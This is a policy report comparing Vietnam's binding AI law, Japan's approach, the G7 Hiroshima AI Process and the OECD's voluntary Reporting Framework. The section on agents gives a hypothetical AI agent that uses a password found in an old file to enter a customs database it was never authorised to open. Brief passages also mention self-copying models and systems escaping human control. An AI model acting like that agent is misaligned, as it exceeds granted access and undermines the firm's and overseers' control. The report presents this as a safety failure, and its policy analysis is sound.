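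The third word, "trustworthy", may cause more trouble, although its translations look closer. In both languages, the related noun can mean just reliability. Japan's communications ministry uses *shinraisei* to mean that a system works as required, while the Japanese translation of the Hiroshima principles uses it for "trustworthiness". The Vietnamese government's news service, VGP, translates *độ tin cậy* as "reliability" in its English version of the law, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A face-recognition camera that never makes a mistake is reliable, but whether it is trustworthy depends on who is using it and why.

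### The values each side attaches

The G7 ties trustworthy AI to a type of political system. In its principles, it asks organisations to respect democracy and due process as well as human rights, and not to use advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) describes the rule of law and democratic values as principles the leaders share. That December, the G7's digital ministers (2023) presented the finished framework as evidence that democracies can act quickly to keep advanced AI in line with their values.

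Vietnam's AI law has a different mix of aims. Article 4 begins with human-centred AI, then lists guarantees for human rights, privacy, national and public interests, and national security. It also calls for fairness, transparency, human control and respect for Vietnam's cultural values. Article 7 prohibits using AI to make or spread fake content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. Under Article 26, as given in English in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, a national ethics framework is to protect people's health, honour, dignity and "spiritual life", and to respect human rights and citizens' rights.

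Nguyen (2025), then science minister, said in *Opening remarks by Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* that AI must stay in a narrow corridor between chaos and control, where a strong state safeguards human values and an open society encourages creativity.

The two lists overlap a good deal, and an engineer testing a hiring tool for bias could use either. Vietnam has also adopted the language of the rule of law. In August 2026, for instance, it called for AI development grounded in the rule of law, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam calls for AI development grounded in rule of law, transparency* (2026). Article 4 does not include democracy, and it sets no priority between human rights and national security when they conflict.

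The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which both countries have joined, lets states limit speech by law where this is necessary for national security or public order. Vietnam's constitution contains a similar rule. The main difference is who decides what is necessary. Japan's Supreme Court can strike down a law that violates the constitution. Vietnam has only one legal party and its courts lack this power, so the people who restrict a right also largely judge whether the restriction was necessary.

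### Surveillance and the filtering of speech

Some AI systems could pass a technical test of safety and security even if people object to how they are used, so those objections have to rest on "trustworthy". For example, police could use a city's face-recognition cameras to identify everyone at a protest, with few errors and no one outside the police able to access the images. A platform could use a language model to remove posts that criticise officials, and almost never remove the wrong ones.

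Human rights organisations have long criticised Vietnam's control of the internet. In 2020 Amnesty International accused Facebook and YouTube of helping the authorities censor peaceful criticism. In 2024 Human Rights Watch called on the government to repeal Decree 147, which requires social media companies to verify users' identities and remove content quickly when the authorities demand it. These criticisms are relevant because AI makes it much easier to read, match and delete posts on a large scale, although neither was about AI or the cooperation with Japan.

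A third criticism, from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, concerns the phrase itself. In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, the group objected to the General Assembly's decision to leave out military AI. It argued that blanket exemptions for the military and national security are inconsistent with international law, and that words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" should apply to military systems at least as much as to civilian ones.

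The objection applies even more strongly to Vietnam's law, whose wider exemption covers AI used solely for defence, security or state encryption. A face-recognition system that only the security police use could therefore fall outside the law. But police work is normally civilian, so it falls within the scope of the UN resolution that Vietnam co-sponsored, in which the Assembly asks states to stop using AI that they cannot operate in line with international human rights law. If the same cameras also managed traffic, Vietnam's law would presumably apply, because security would no longer be their only purpose. The European Union's AI Act also exempts national security, but it covers ordinary police use.

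The Hiroshima principles are of little help with face recognition. Public bodies can follow them, but they concern the most advanced AI systems, and most face recognition is an older and narrower kind.

Vietnam's foreign ministry has regularly called such reports inaccurate and said that the country protects freedom of expression under its laws. *Proactively shaping the rules in the digital era*, published in the ministry's newspaper, Báo Quốc tế, argues that the drafters aligned the new AI law with the human rights treaties Vietnam has joined, including the covenant on civil and political rights. The law partly supports this claim, since it prohibits using AI to manipulate people or exploit the vulnerable, and collecting data for AI in breach of data protection law. However, these prohibitions do little to protect the protester if the police system is exempt.

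Supporters of wide membership have a separate argument that does not depend on Vietnam having a good record. The sponsors of the UN resolution stressed the urgent need to reach a global consensus, avoid fragmented rules and give developing countries a real part in the discussion. The G7 invited input from other nations and accepted that each jurisdiction would apply the principles in its own way. A Vietnamese hospital needs reliable AI regardless of how the police use cameras, and excluding Vietnam from talks on testing would probably not change its internet policy. Some groups that campaign for democratic values also prefer to take part. One of them, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has joined the Partners Community, the Hiroshima AI Process's group for companies and other organisations, and publishes *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide to the process's documents.

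This is a good argument for cooperating on hospitals, banks and schools, but a weaker one for expecting membership to improve a government's conduct. That would require someone to raise the subject, and press reports of the October workshop mention neither surveillance nor speech. Talk of safe AI also doesn't commit Vietnam to the G7's political values. In September 2026 its deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, spoke of building a "safe AI future" with China and ASEAN, based on each country's governance capacity and trust among partners, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam proposes three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China* (2026).

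### An agent that acts outside its instructions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's servers, so it can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. A shipping firm in Hai Phong, for example, might use an agent built on an American model to speed up its paperwork. If the agent found a password in an old file and used it to enter a customs database that nobody had told it to open, that would be a safety failure, even if no outsider had attacked the firm's system and the paperwork was finished on time. A check for intruders or for finished work might miss it, and a more capable agent could do more damage.

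The developer can best prevent this because it trains and tests the model and can withdraw it. But companies in the United States and China build the leading models. Vietnamese and Japanese companies build smaller models, often for their own languages, but the two countries are otherwise mainly customers.

On paper, the Hiroshima principles apply to the leading developers. The G7 asks them to have both their own staff and outsiders test a system before release, to watch for problems afterwards, and to share information about dangerous capabilities, including unintended ones. It also asks for information on "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards", but AI actors in these texts are the people and organisations that build or use AI, so the clause covers human misuse and not the actions of an agent like the one in Hai Phong. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for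 Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* comes closer to covering such an agent, since its list of risks includes models that copy themselves. But the code is voluntary, so a developer in California can ignore it without breaking any promise to Vietnam or Japan.

The documents between the two countries add little. ASEAN and Japan call for "meaningful human oversight" throughout a system's life and for joint work on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). A benchmark for whether agents stay within their permissions would fit that plan, but the ministers did not ask for one. The AI items on the prime ministers' list of May 2026 would help the two countries build and use more AI, but none deals with losing control of it. The October workshop's sessions on company risk management and on assessing safety and reliability would have been the natural place to discuss agents,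 but the press reports do not mention agents.

National law has more force once an agent is operating in Vietnam. The AI law covers foreign organisations active in the country and requires providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Officials could have the Hai Phong agent switched off. That power comes from Vietnam's parliament and would exist without any cooperation with Japan. None of the published commitments requires Vietnam's science ministry to warn its Japanese counterpart, even if a company in Osaka were running the same agent at the same time.

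The cooperation's principles therefore cover the most advanced models, but its practical work hardly does. It gives the two countries no control over a dangerous model that is still inside a developer's laboratory. Governments with leading developers on their territory are better placed to test models before release, and Vietnam and Japan, as customers, would only duplicate that work. After release, however, customers see failures that developers miss, since an American company is unlikely to have tried its agent on a Vietnamese customs system. The twelfth Hiroshima principle already encourages organisations that use AI to share what they learn about new risks, but the two ministries have not announced a channel for doing so.

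## The Hiroshima AI Process and its voluntary reports

The Hiroshima AI Process consists of a few documents and a questionnaire, and it has no treaty or inspectors. Japan has sought support for it from governments outside the G7, including Vietnam's.

### From a summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and told their ministers to start talks on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Those talks became the Hiroshima AI Process. By 30 October the leaders had agreed on eleven guiding principles for developers of advanced AI and on the Code of Conduct, which has the same eleven headings with more detail under each.

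On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers combined these texts with others in a Comprehensive Policy Framework, and the leaders endorsed it five days later. Slides on the G7 process that Japan's communications ministry prepared in December 2025 list its four parts:

- an OECD report on how G7 countries see generative AI;
- the guiding principles, by then twelve, for everyone who builds or uses AI;
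- the Code of Conduct for developers;
- joint projects, such as research on countering disinformation.

Companies report on the Code of Conduct. Its eleven actions can be grouped by purpose.

| Purpose | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | Assess and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life; watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release |
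| Informing others | Publish what a system can and cannot do; share information and report incidents; adopt and disclose policies for managing risk |
| Protecting systems and content | Guard against intruders and insiders; help people recognise AI-made content, for example with watermarks |
| Protecting data | Control the data that goes into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property |
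| Research and public benefit | Study how to make AI safer; help write technical standards; apply AI to problems such as climate change and disease |

In its code of conduct, the G7 leaves the hardest decisions to developers. It asks them to test their systems before release, but does not specify the tests, the acceptable level of risk or the result that should stop a release. Two developers could both follow the code even if one released a model that the other would have held back. The G7 also encourages developers to apply AI to problems such as climate change and disease, which may be worthwhile but does not make a system safer.

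In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Participants complained about repetitive questions and unclear terms, and worried about what would happen to confidential information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*. The G7 finalised the questions in December, and the OECD opened the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025.

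### How the Reporting Framework works

The OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), or a country that has formally adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. GPAI is an intergovernmental group that now works jointly with the OECD. The organisation may be a developer or a deployer, meaning one that uses AI in its own products or work.

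In the first version it had to answer 39 questions in seven sections, partly by choosing from fixed answers and partly in its own words. The sections covered:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and protecting information;
- publishing information about advanced systems;
- internal governance and the handling of incidents;
- marking AI-made content and tracing where it came from;
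- research on safety and on risks to society;
- benefits for people and the world.

For example, the OECD asked organisations how they classify AI risks and whether they use labels or watermarks so that people can recognise AI-made content.

The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. OECD staff check only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They may ask for supporting information, which the OECD does not publish. The OECD then lists the organisation's name and logo, but this does not endorse the organisation or certify that it follows the code.

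Organisations are supposed to report every year. The OECD may remove one that fails to do so, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts against what it reported. Removal on the last ground is the closest thing to a penalty in the scheme, but the rules make nobody responsible for detecting such conduct, so the OECD would probably have to learn of it from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee.

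### The Friends Group and what joining requires

Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, launched the Friends Group in Paris on 2 May 2024, during the OECD's annual meeting of ministers. The group began with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It had grown to 59 by November 2025 and 66 by March 2026. The November 2025 list included the United States, India and the European Union, but not China.

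Joining the group requires very little. *Supporters*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes it as a voluntary framework of countries that support the spirit of the process. This definition doesn't require members to pass a law, pay a fee or persuade companies to report. The ministry's slides state explicitly that members of the Partners Community, which it launched in February 2025 with 16 companies and other organisations, take on no obligations, financial or otherwise. Membership numbers therefore show how many governments Japan has persuaded to support the principles, but not how many apply them.

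At the group's online and in-person meetings, officials compare their AI policies and hear from companies and researchers. Japan also hopes that member governments will encourage their own developers to use the Reporting Framework.

### Vietnam's membership

Vietnam joined the Friends Group on 2 December 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Two other ASEAN countries had joined earlier that year, Brunei in May and Cambodia in September.

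Vietnamese officials attended the Friends Group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, as guests of Japan's foreign ministry. The ministry had invited AI policy officials from seven countries to Japan for a week. Delegates came from 34 of the group's 66 members, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine countries, including Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, sent ministers, but Vietnam did not. The Malaysian and Cambodian ministers gave keynote speeches.

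Most of the week was about business and research. *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists several sessions where start-ups presented their products, and visits to a drone manufacturer, a telecoms company, a University of Tokyo laboratory and the research institute RIKEN. The officials met Japan's AI Safety Institute, which works on how to evaluate AI systems, at a lunch with three other research institutes. They could have learned a lot about Japanese companies' products during the week, but they had little scheduled time to learn how Japan tests AI.

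In Quang Ninh, Koizumi praised Vietnam's active role. The public evidence for that role is mainly the October workshop itself and Vietnam's attendance at the Tokyo meeting. Vietnam may have contributed more in the online meetings.

### The Action Plan 2026

At the end of the Tokyo meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan for the following year. The plan has seven voluntary activities in two parts, one on governing AI and the other on putting it to use.

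| Activity | Named leaders |
|---|---|
| **Governing AI** | |
| Workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the Reporting Framework | OECD; Japan's communications ministry; Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Seminars and round tables on governance and transparency | Japan's communications ministry; Egypt's communications ministry; Singapore's media and telecoms regulator (IMDA); Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT, Rakuten; Asian Productivity Organization, CAIDP, ISACA (an association for IT auditors and similar professions), SaferAI (a European non-profit) |
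| Sharing governance experience on websites | Anthropic, Autodesk, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, Salesforce; Asian Productivity Organization, CAIDP, UN Development Programme |
| A group study of interoperability | Japan's communications ministry; IMDA; Fayston Preparatory School (South Korea) |
| **Putting AI to use** | |
| Sharing examples and policies for using AI | Japan's communications ministry; Anthropic, Autodesk, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce; Business Software Alliance, CAIDP, UN Development Programme, GPAI expert centres |
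| AI Academy courses for member countries | World Bank; Japan's communications ministry |
| Programmes for young people with AI talent | Asian Productivity Organization, Japan International Cooperation Agency, Microsoft, GPAI expert centres |

Vietnam does not appear in the plan or its annex, nor does any Vietnamese company or institute. Singapore and Thailand are the only ASEAN countries with a leading role, and Singapore has the most to do. It is co-leading a workshop on the performance and safety of chatbots and the comparison of the Code of Conduct with ASEAN's guide. It also wants to hold a session on the risks of AI agents.

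The annex, where each organisation describes its contribution, contains both publicity and new work. Autodesk, an American maker of design software, reports that it has given more than 150 million students and educators free access to its tools. SaferAI promises a workshop on how to model large-scale risks to society from the most advanced AI.

Some of the promised work has taken place. Thailand's foreign ministry and the OECD held their workshop in Bangkok on 30 and 31 March, two weeks after the plan came out. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that participants discussed a set of policy tools that the OECD is developing for emerging and developing countries. CAIDP has also published its promised web page about the Hiroshima AI Process.

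The October workshop is not among the listed projects. It fits the general description of seminars and round tables on AI governance, which Japan's communications ministry helps lead, so the ministry could reasonably count it towards the plan, but almost any meeting about AI governance would qualify. A session teaching Vietnamese companies to complete the questionnaire would have matched the planned workshops on the Reporting Framework more closely, but the press reported no such session from Quang Ninh.

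### Who has reported

Companies based in Vietnam could not file a report, which was a practical obstacle to such a session. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a January 2026 study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, listed Vietnam among 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations were not eligible to report on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The telecoms group VNPT, for example, could not report on how it followed the Code of Conduct, even though Vietnam's government could support the code in Tokyo. FPT might have been able to report through its Japanese branch if the OECD accepted that branch as an organisation based in Japan.

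The rules for the 2026 pilot still required organisations to be based in an eligible country. Vietnam could become eligible by joining GPAI or by adhering to the OECD's recommendation on AI, which is open to countries outside the OECD. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, according to the OECD. Adherence would do more than another workshop to advance the Friends Group's stated aim of getting more developers to report.

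By late November 2025, 24 organisations had filed reports. Japan had nine of them and the United States seven. Canada and Germany had two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. None was Vietnamese. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not. CAIDP counted 25 reporters on 4 May 2026, only one more than in November.

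In an appendix, Bogen and colleagues class 18 of the 24 reporting organisations as large, three as medium-sized and three as micro-enterprises. Microsoft filed the longest report, at 60 pages. Fayston Preparatory School's report was 14 pages long and Anthropic's was 10.

### What researchers found in the reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. Larger technology companies had more advanced ways of evaluating risk and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Many organisations reported adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Developers of highly capable models also reported setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had gone beyond trials of watermarks and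 similar technical markers.

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, some participants said preparing a report had helped their own organisation because technical staff, lawyers and managers had to agree on who was responsible for what.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the reporting companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and NTT. Iida Yoichi, who chairs the Friends Group, summarised their findings in a November 2025 presentation. Collecting information from many departments was laborious but gave companies a better overview. Some struggled to persuade senior managers that reporting was worth the effort, because few people had heard of the scheme. They were also unsure which AI systems to cover, and whether they were writing for officials, business customers or the public.

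Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Organisations described testing programmes but rarely gave results such as error rates, and they often did not separate what they already did from what they planned. The questions were partly at fault because many asked whether an organisation did something but not how. A company could therefore state that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data.

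The survey had 110 responses, but the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not represent the wider AI community. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, help fund Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. Readers can still easily check the criticisms against the reports, which are public.

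None of these studies measured whether companies became safer after reporting. Bogen and colleagues asked those who had submitted reports whether the process had encouraged changes in their internal policies, but did not publish a tally of the answers. The evidence for a change in conduct is therefore mostly companies' own accounts of better coordination.

### Why the OECD revised the framework

Most of the revision stems from problems that researchers and companies found. At a meeting in Paris in November 2025, OECD staff proposed combining fixed answers with free text, giving developers and deployers different questions, and publicising the scheme more widely. Japan's delegate, Teramura, probably the same official who joined the October workshop online, asked for reports that are easier to read and more consideration for small companies. In December, the G7's ministers also asked the OECD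 to make the reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP.

Small companies had trouble with the first version partly because many of them build products on other companies' models. For example, an Osaka firm selling a customer service chatbot built on an American model may not know what data the developer used or how the developer tested the model. Such a firm would have had to leave some answers nearly empty, which might have made it look careless.

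The OECD announced a pilot of the new version at the Friends Group's March 2026 meeting, and organisations from seven countries tried it. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May. According to the OECD (2026), it separates model developers, application developers and deployers so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also accounts for AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue.

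More than 50 organisations had promised to use version 2.0 by the time it opened, twice as many as had ever reported. Many are French companies, probably because the launch took place under France's G7 presidency. FPT and VNPT are not on the list. Anthropic and Google are not on it either, although both reported in 2025. They may still take part, since organisations can file at any time and Anthropic told the Friends Group in March that it reports through the framework. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next review, which should show how many of the organisations that made the promise have reported.

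### Whether voluntary reporting improves conduct

The case for voluntary reporting as a way to make AI safer depends on four claims:

1. Companies report accurately.
2. Readers can compare the reports.
3. Comparison puts pressure on companies that do badly.
4. That pressure improves what companies do.

The OECD does not check whether companies' answers are true, so a company could describe a testing programme that hardly exists. Defenders of the scheme can reply that lying in public is risky, because employees, customers and competitors can read the report, and in many countries a false statement could lead to a case under consumer or securities law.

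That is a fair answer to the fear of outright lies, but omissions are harder to catch. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied public material, mostly annual reports and other company documents, for 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample left out several leading developers that are not publicly traded. Still, companies that omit a serious risk elsewhere could do the same in a questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked. This would help with accuracy but would not by itself reveal what is missing.

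Of the 24 reports, 13 described practices across the whole company, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused more on a specific model. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can change after filing their reports. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers would struggle to tell from such reports which one tests more thoroughly.

Version 2.0 should be better in this respect because it has fixed answers and separate questions for each role. These will help readers see who has a practice, but the hospital also needs to know how well the practice works. To show that, companies would have to publish figures, such as how often a model gave dangerous advice in a standard test.

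Few people outside the field are likely to read the reports, and even among respondents to a survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half knew of the framework only in general terms. Companies also face few consequences for staying silent. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework had filed a report. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, so a company that stays silent is not unusual.

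A public ranking would create more pressure, but the reporting companies strongly oppose one. They argue that it would punish honesty, because a company that admitted a weakness could rank below one that hid it. This argument has some merit as long as nobody checks the answers. But if a poor report has no consequences, readers can only hope that companies will improve out of embarrassment.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers count a good report in a supplier's favour, which could put pressure on suppliers without a ranking. This would suit Vietnam, because a Vietnamese ministry can ask an American or Japanese supplier for its report even if Vietnamese companies cannot file one. The ministry could then ask about any gaps in it before signing a contract.

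A company under pressure might improve its report without changing its systems. CAIDP belongs to the Partners Community, but it told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give enough legal clarity to protect human rights. It asked for enforceable rules, including a duty to shut down AI systems that escape human control.

When British law began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. This is evidence that disclosure can change conduct, but the Hiroshima reports are voluntary, and AI safety has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of emissions.

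Companies say that answering the questions made them sort out responsibilities and find gaps. Of the possible benefits, this one has the most direct support, and it could happen even if nobody read the answers. Vietnamese companies such as FPT or VNPT could benefit in this way before Vietnam becomes eligible, since the questions are public and can be worked through privately.

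## Vietnam's binding law and Japan's law without penalties

Vietnam and Japan support the same voluntary Code of Conduct internationally, but their domestic AI laws are very different. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence requires companies to classify their AI systems by risk and check the riskiest ones before anyone uses them. Lawmakers left the fines for breaking the law to a later decree. Japan's AI Promotion Act mainly gives tasks to the government. It also places a legal duty on companies, but has no penalty for ignoring it.

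### Who must comply with Vietnam's law, and from when

The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced all the general AI provisions of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The Assembly had passed that earlier law only in June 2025.

Companies whose systems were already in use on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 for systems in health, education and finance. They can keep running these systems in the meantime, unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm and order them to stop.

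The law applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, and their duties depend on their role. In VGP's translation, a developer builds or trains a system, a provider puts it on the market or into use under its own name, a deployer uses it for professional or commercial purposes, and a user interacts with it directly. Suppose an Osaka company sells a chatbot built on an American company's model to hotels in Hanoi. The American company is a developer, the Osaka company is the provider, the hotels are deployers and their guests are users. The Osaka company has the most duties, although it may know little about how the model works.

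Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If an outside body must certify the system, the provider also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Decree 142, the government's main implementing decree, does not clarify how this applies to services supplied online from abroad, according to a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

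According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, lets some systems avoid the two stricter risk classes. These include tools for internal use, office software, technical editing, some back-end processing, and AI in games, films and art. Defence, security and state encryption have a separate exemption.

### Three risk classes

Much of Vietnam's law comes from the European Union's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. The risk classes are the clearest example.

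| Class | Which systems | What the provider does before use | How officials check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Those that could significantly harm life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Prepares a file, notifies the science ministry, completes a conformity assessment | Regular inspections, and after signs of a violation |
| Medium | Those that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | Prepares a file, notifies the science ministry | Reports, random checks or independent assessments |
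| Low | All others | Nothing compulsory, though the state encourages publishing basic information | After an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it |

Providers classify their own systems and can ask the science ministry for guidance if they are unsure. Deployers keep the provider's classification, but if they change a system in a way that creates new or greater risks, they must reclassify it with the provider. Officials who find an error or a dishonest declaration can demand a new classification or suspend the system.

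The file describes the system's purpose, where and by whom it will be used, its main input data and the measures against risk. Providers generally do not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data, and they can reuse a data protection assessment they have already written. They then send a notice through a national AI portal, which automatically issues an identification code. A provider can therefore have a code for a system that no official has looked at.

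Vietnam's law has no separate risk class for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whereas the EU places separate duties on their developers. In Vietnam, the class depends on the system a company builds with the model. An agent that handles shipping paperwork would probably count as medium or low risk, however capable its model is.

### The list of high-risk systems

The prime minister's office settled which systems count as high-risk in Decision 33, which took effect on 15 August 2026. It lists 46 systems, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026):

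- transport: 31, including autonomous driving, air traffic management and collision avoidance;
- ethnic and religious affairs: seven, including systems that approve or reject applications without review by the competent authority;
- education: three, including systems that mark exams or rank students automatically;
- health: two, covering surgical robots and other machines that treat patients;
- banking: two, covering high-value transactions and lending decisions made without human approval;
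- court proceedings: one, for large-scale biometric identification in public civil cases.

The seven entries on ethnic and religious affairs are unusual by international standards. Báo Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) mentions systems that score files to decide which people and areas benefit from policies for ethnic minorities. An error in such a system could cause a poor village to lose its support, possibly without the villagers ever learning why.

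The list's six sectors do not include recruitment, although the EU treats AI for hiring as high-risk. Neither of the health entries appears to cover software that reads X-rays. The list also does little to address police use of face recognition, which human rights groups fear, since its only entry on court proceedings concerns civil cases.

Several entries on the list apply only if no human approves what the system does. A bank could therefore take its lending system off the list by having a credit officer approve every loan. If the officer reads the files, this upholds the law's principle that AI must not replace human authority and responsibility. But an officer who clicks through hundreds of files a day would add little protection, and the bank would still avoid the conformity assessment.

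### What providers of high-risk systems must do

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the law's requirements for high-risk AI. For some systems, a registered or recognised outside body must carry it out. For the rest, the provider can do it itself or hire such a body. Decision 33 specifies which route applies to each listed system. Providers cannot put a high-risk system into use until it passes, and they need a new assessment after significant changes.

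The requirements are mostly about how a company manages the system. Its provider must:

- identify and reduce risks, and review them when the system changes;
- control the quality of the data used for training, testing and operation;
- keep technical files and logs;
- design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene;
- explain its purpose, workings and risks to the authorities, and in more general terms to users and people it affects.

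Deployers have to use the system only for its intended purpose, protect data and make sure people can step in. Lawmakers did not set numerical limits, such as a maximum error rate. Two hospitals could therefore both have compliant surgical robots even if one robot made mistakes more often than the other.

Under the law, explaining a system does not require disclosing its source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. But inspectors can demand logs and training data to find the cause of a violation or incident, and another article, on official secrecy, lists source code among the information that officials may hold. Companies worried about trade secrets may want to know which of these provisions takes priority during an inspection.

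### Labels, incidents and bans

Some duties apply regardless of risk class. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated audio, images and video. Deployers must tell the public that content is AI-made if it could mislead people about real events or persons. They must also visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of real people or events, though film-makers and artists can use a less obtrusive label. The marking rule does not cover text, so a false news article generated by AI would need a notice from its publisher but no machine-readable mark.

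Decree 142 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as deaths, major property damage and disruption of public services. Providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours for an urgent incident and within five working days for other serious ones. A follow-up report is due within 15 days. Providers and deployers must also keep the relevant logs, without which investigators would have trouble working out what an AI agent had done.

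The law bans manipulation, harmful fake content and illegal data collection. It also prohibits disabling or falsifying human control over an AI system. Companies may not remove compulsory labels or hide information they must disclose.

Public bodies have extra duties. An agency must write and publish an impact assessment, leaving out secrets and personal data, before it relies on a high-risk system or one that strongly affects human rights or public interests. The official who makes a decision remains responsible for it. The science minister issued a national AI ethics framework for state bodies and public services on 10 March 2026, according to the Supreme People's Procuracy, Vietnam's national prosecution service. *Chính thức có bộ tiêu chí đánh giá nền tảng AI* (Báo Chính phủ, 2026) reports that the ministry added criteria in June for choosing and testing AI platforms for civil servants.

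### Fines and compensation in Vietnam

An early draft of Vietnam's law would have allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in severe cases, according to VietNamNet. The final law contains no such figure. It provides for administrative penalties, criminal prosecution and compensation, and requires the government to set the details of the administrative penalties. Vietnamese authorities cannot enforce fines until the government issues a decree setting them, as Baker McKenzie pointed out while the law was still a draft.

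The government issued three decrees on fines in related fields between August and November 2026, but none is a general decree on the AI law.

Decree 330, of 19 August, covers cybersecurity and personal data (LuatVietnam, *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection*, 2026). In May, the Ministry of Public Security had proposed using it to punish people who create or spread false content with AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026).

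Decree 401 sets fines for violations in the digital technology industry, up to 200 million dong (roughly 8,000 US dollars) for organisations. It takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists violations such as failing to supply data to an industry database and obstructing lawful research. The AI law removed AI from the digital technology industry law, so the decree probably does not cover a provider who skips a conformity assessment.

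Decree 415, of 19 November, sets fines of up to 100 million dong for organisations that break the rules of supervised trials of new technology (Báo Chính phủ, *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế*, 2026). AI trials follow the same general law on science and technology, so these fines should apply to them.

These fines are small for a large technology company. Vietnam's general ceiling for administrative fines is higher, at 2 billion dong for an organisation, and a draft law would raise it to 3 billion, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Phạt hành chính có thể tăng lên 1,5 tỉ đồng* (2026). The authorities can also order a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. A foreign provider with thousands of Vietnamese customers would probably fear that more than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

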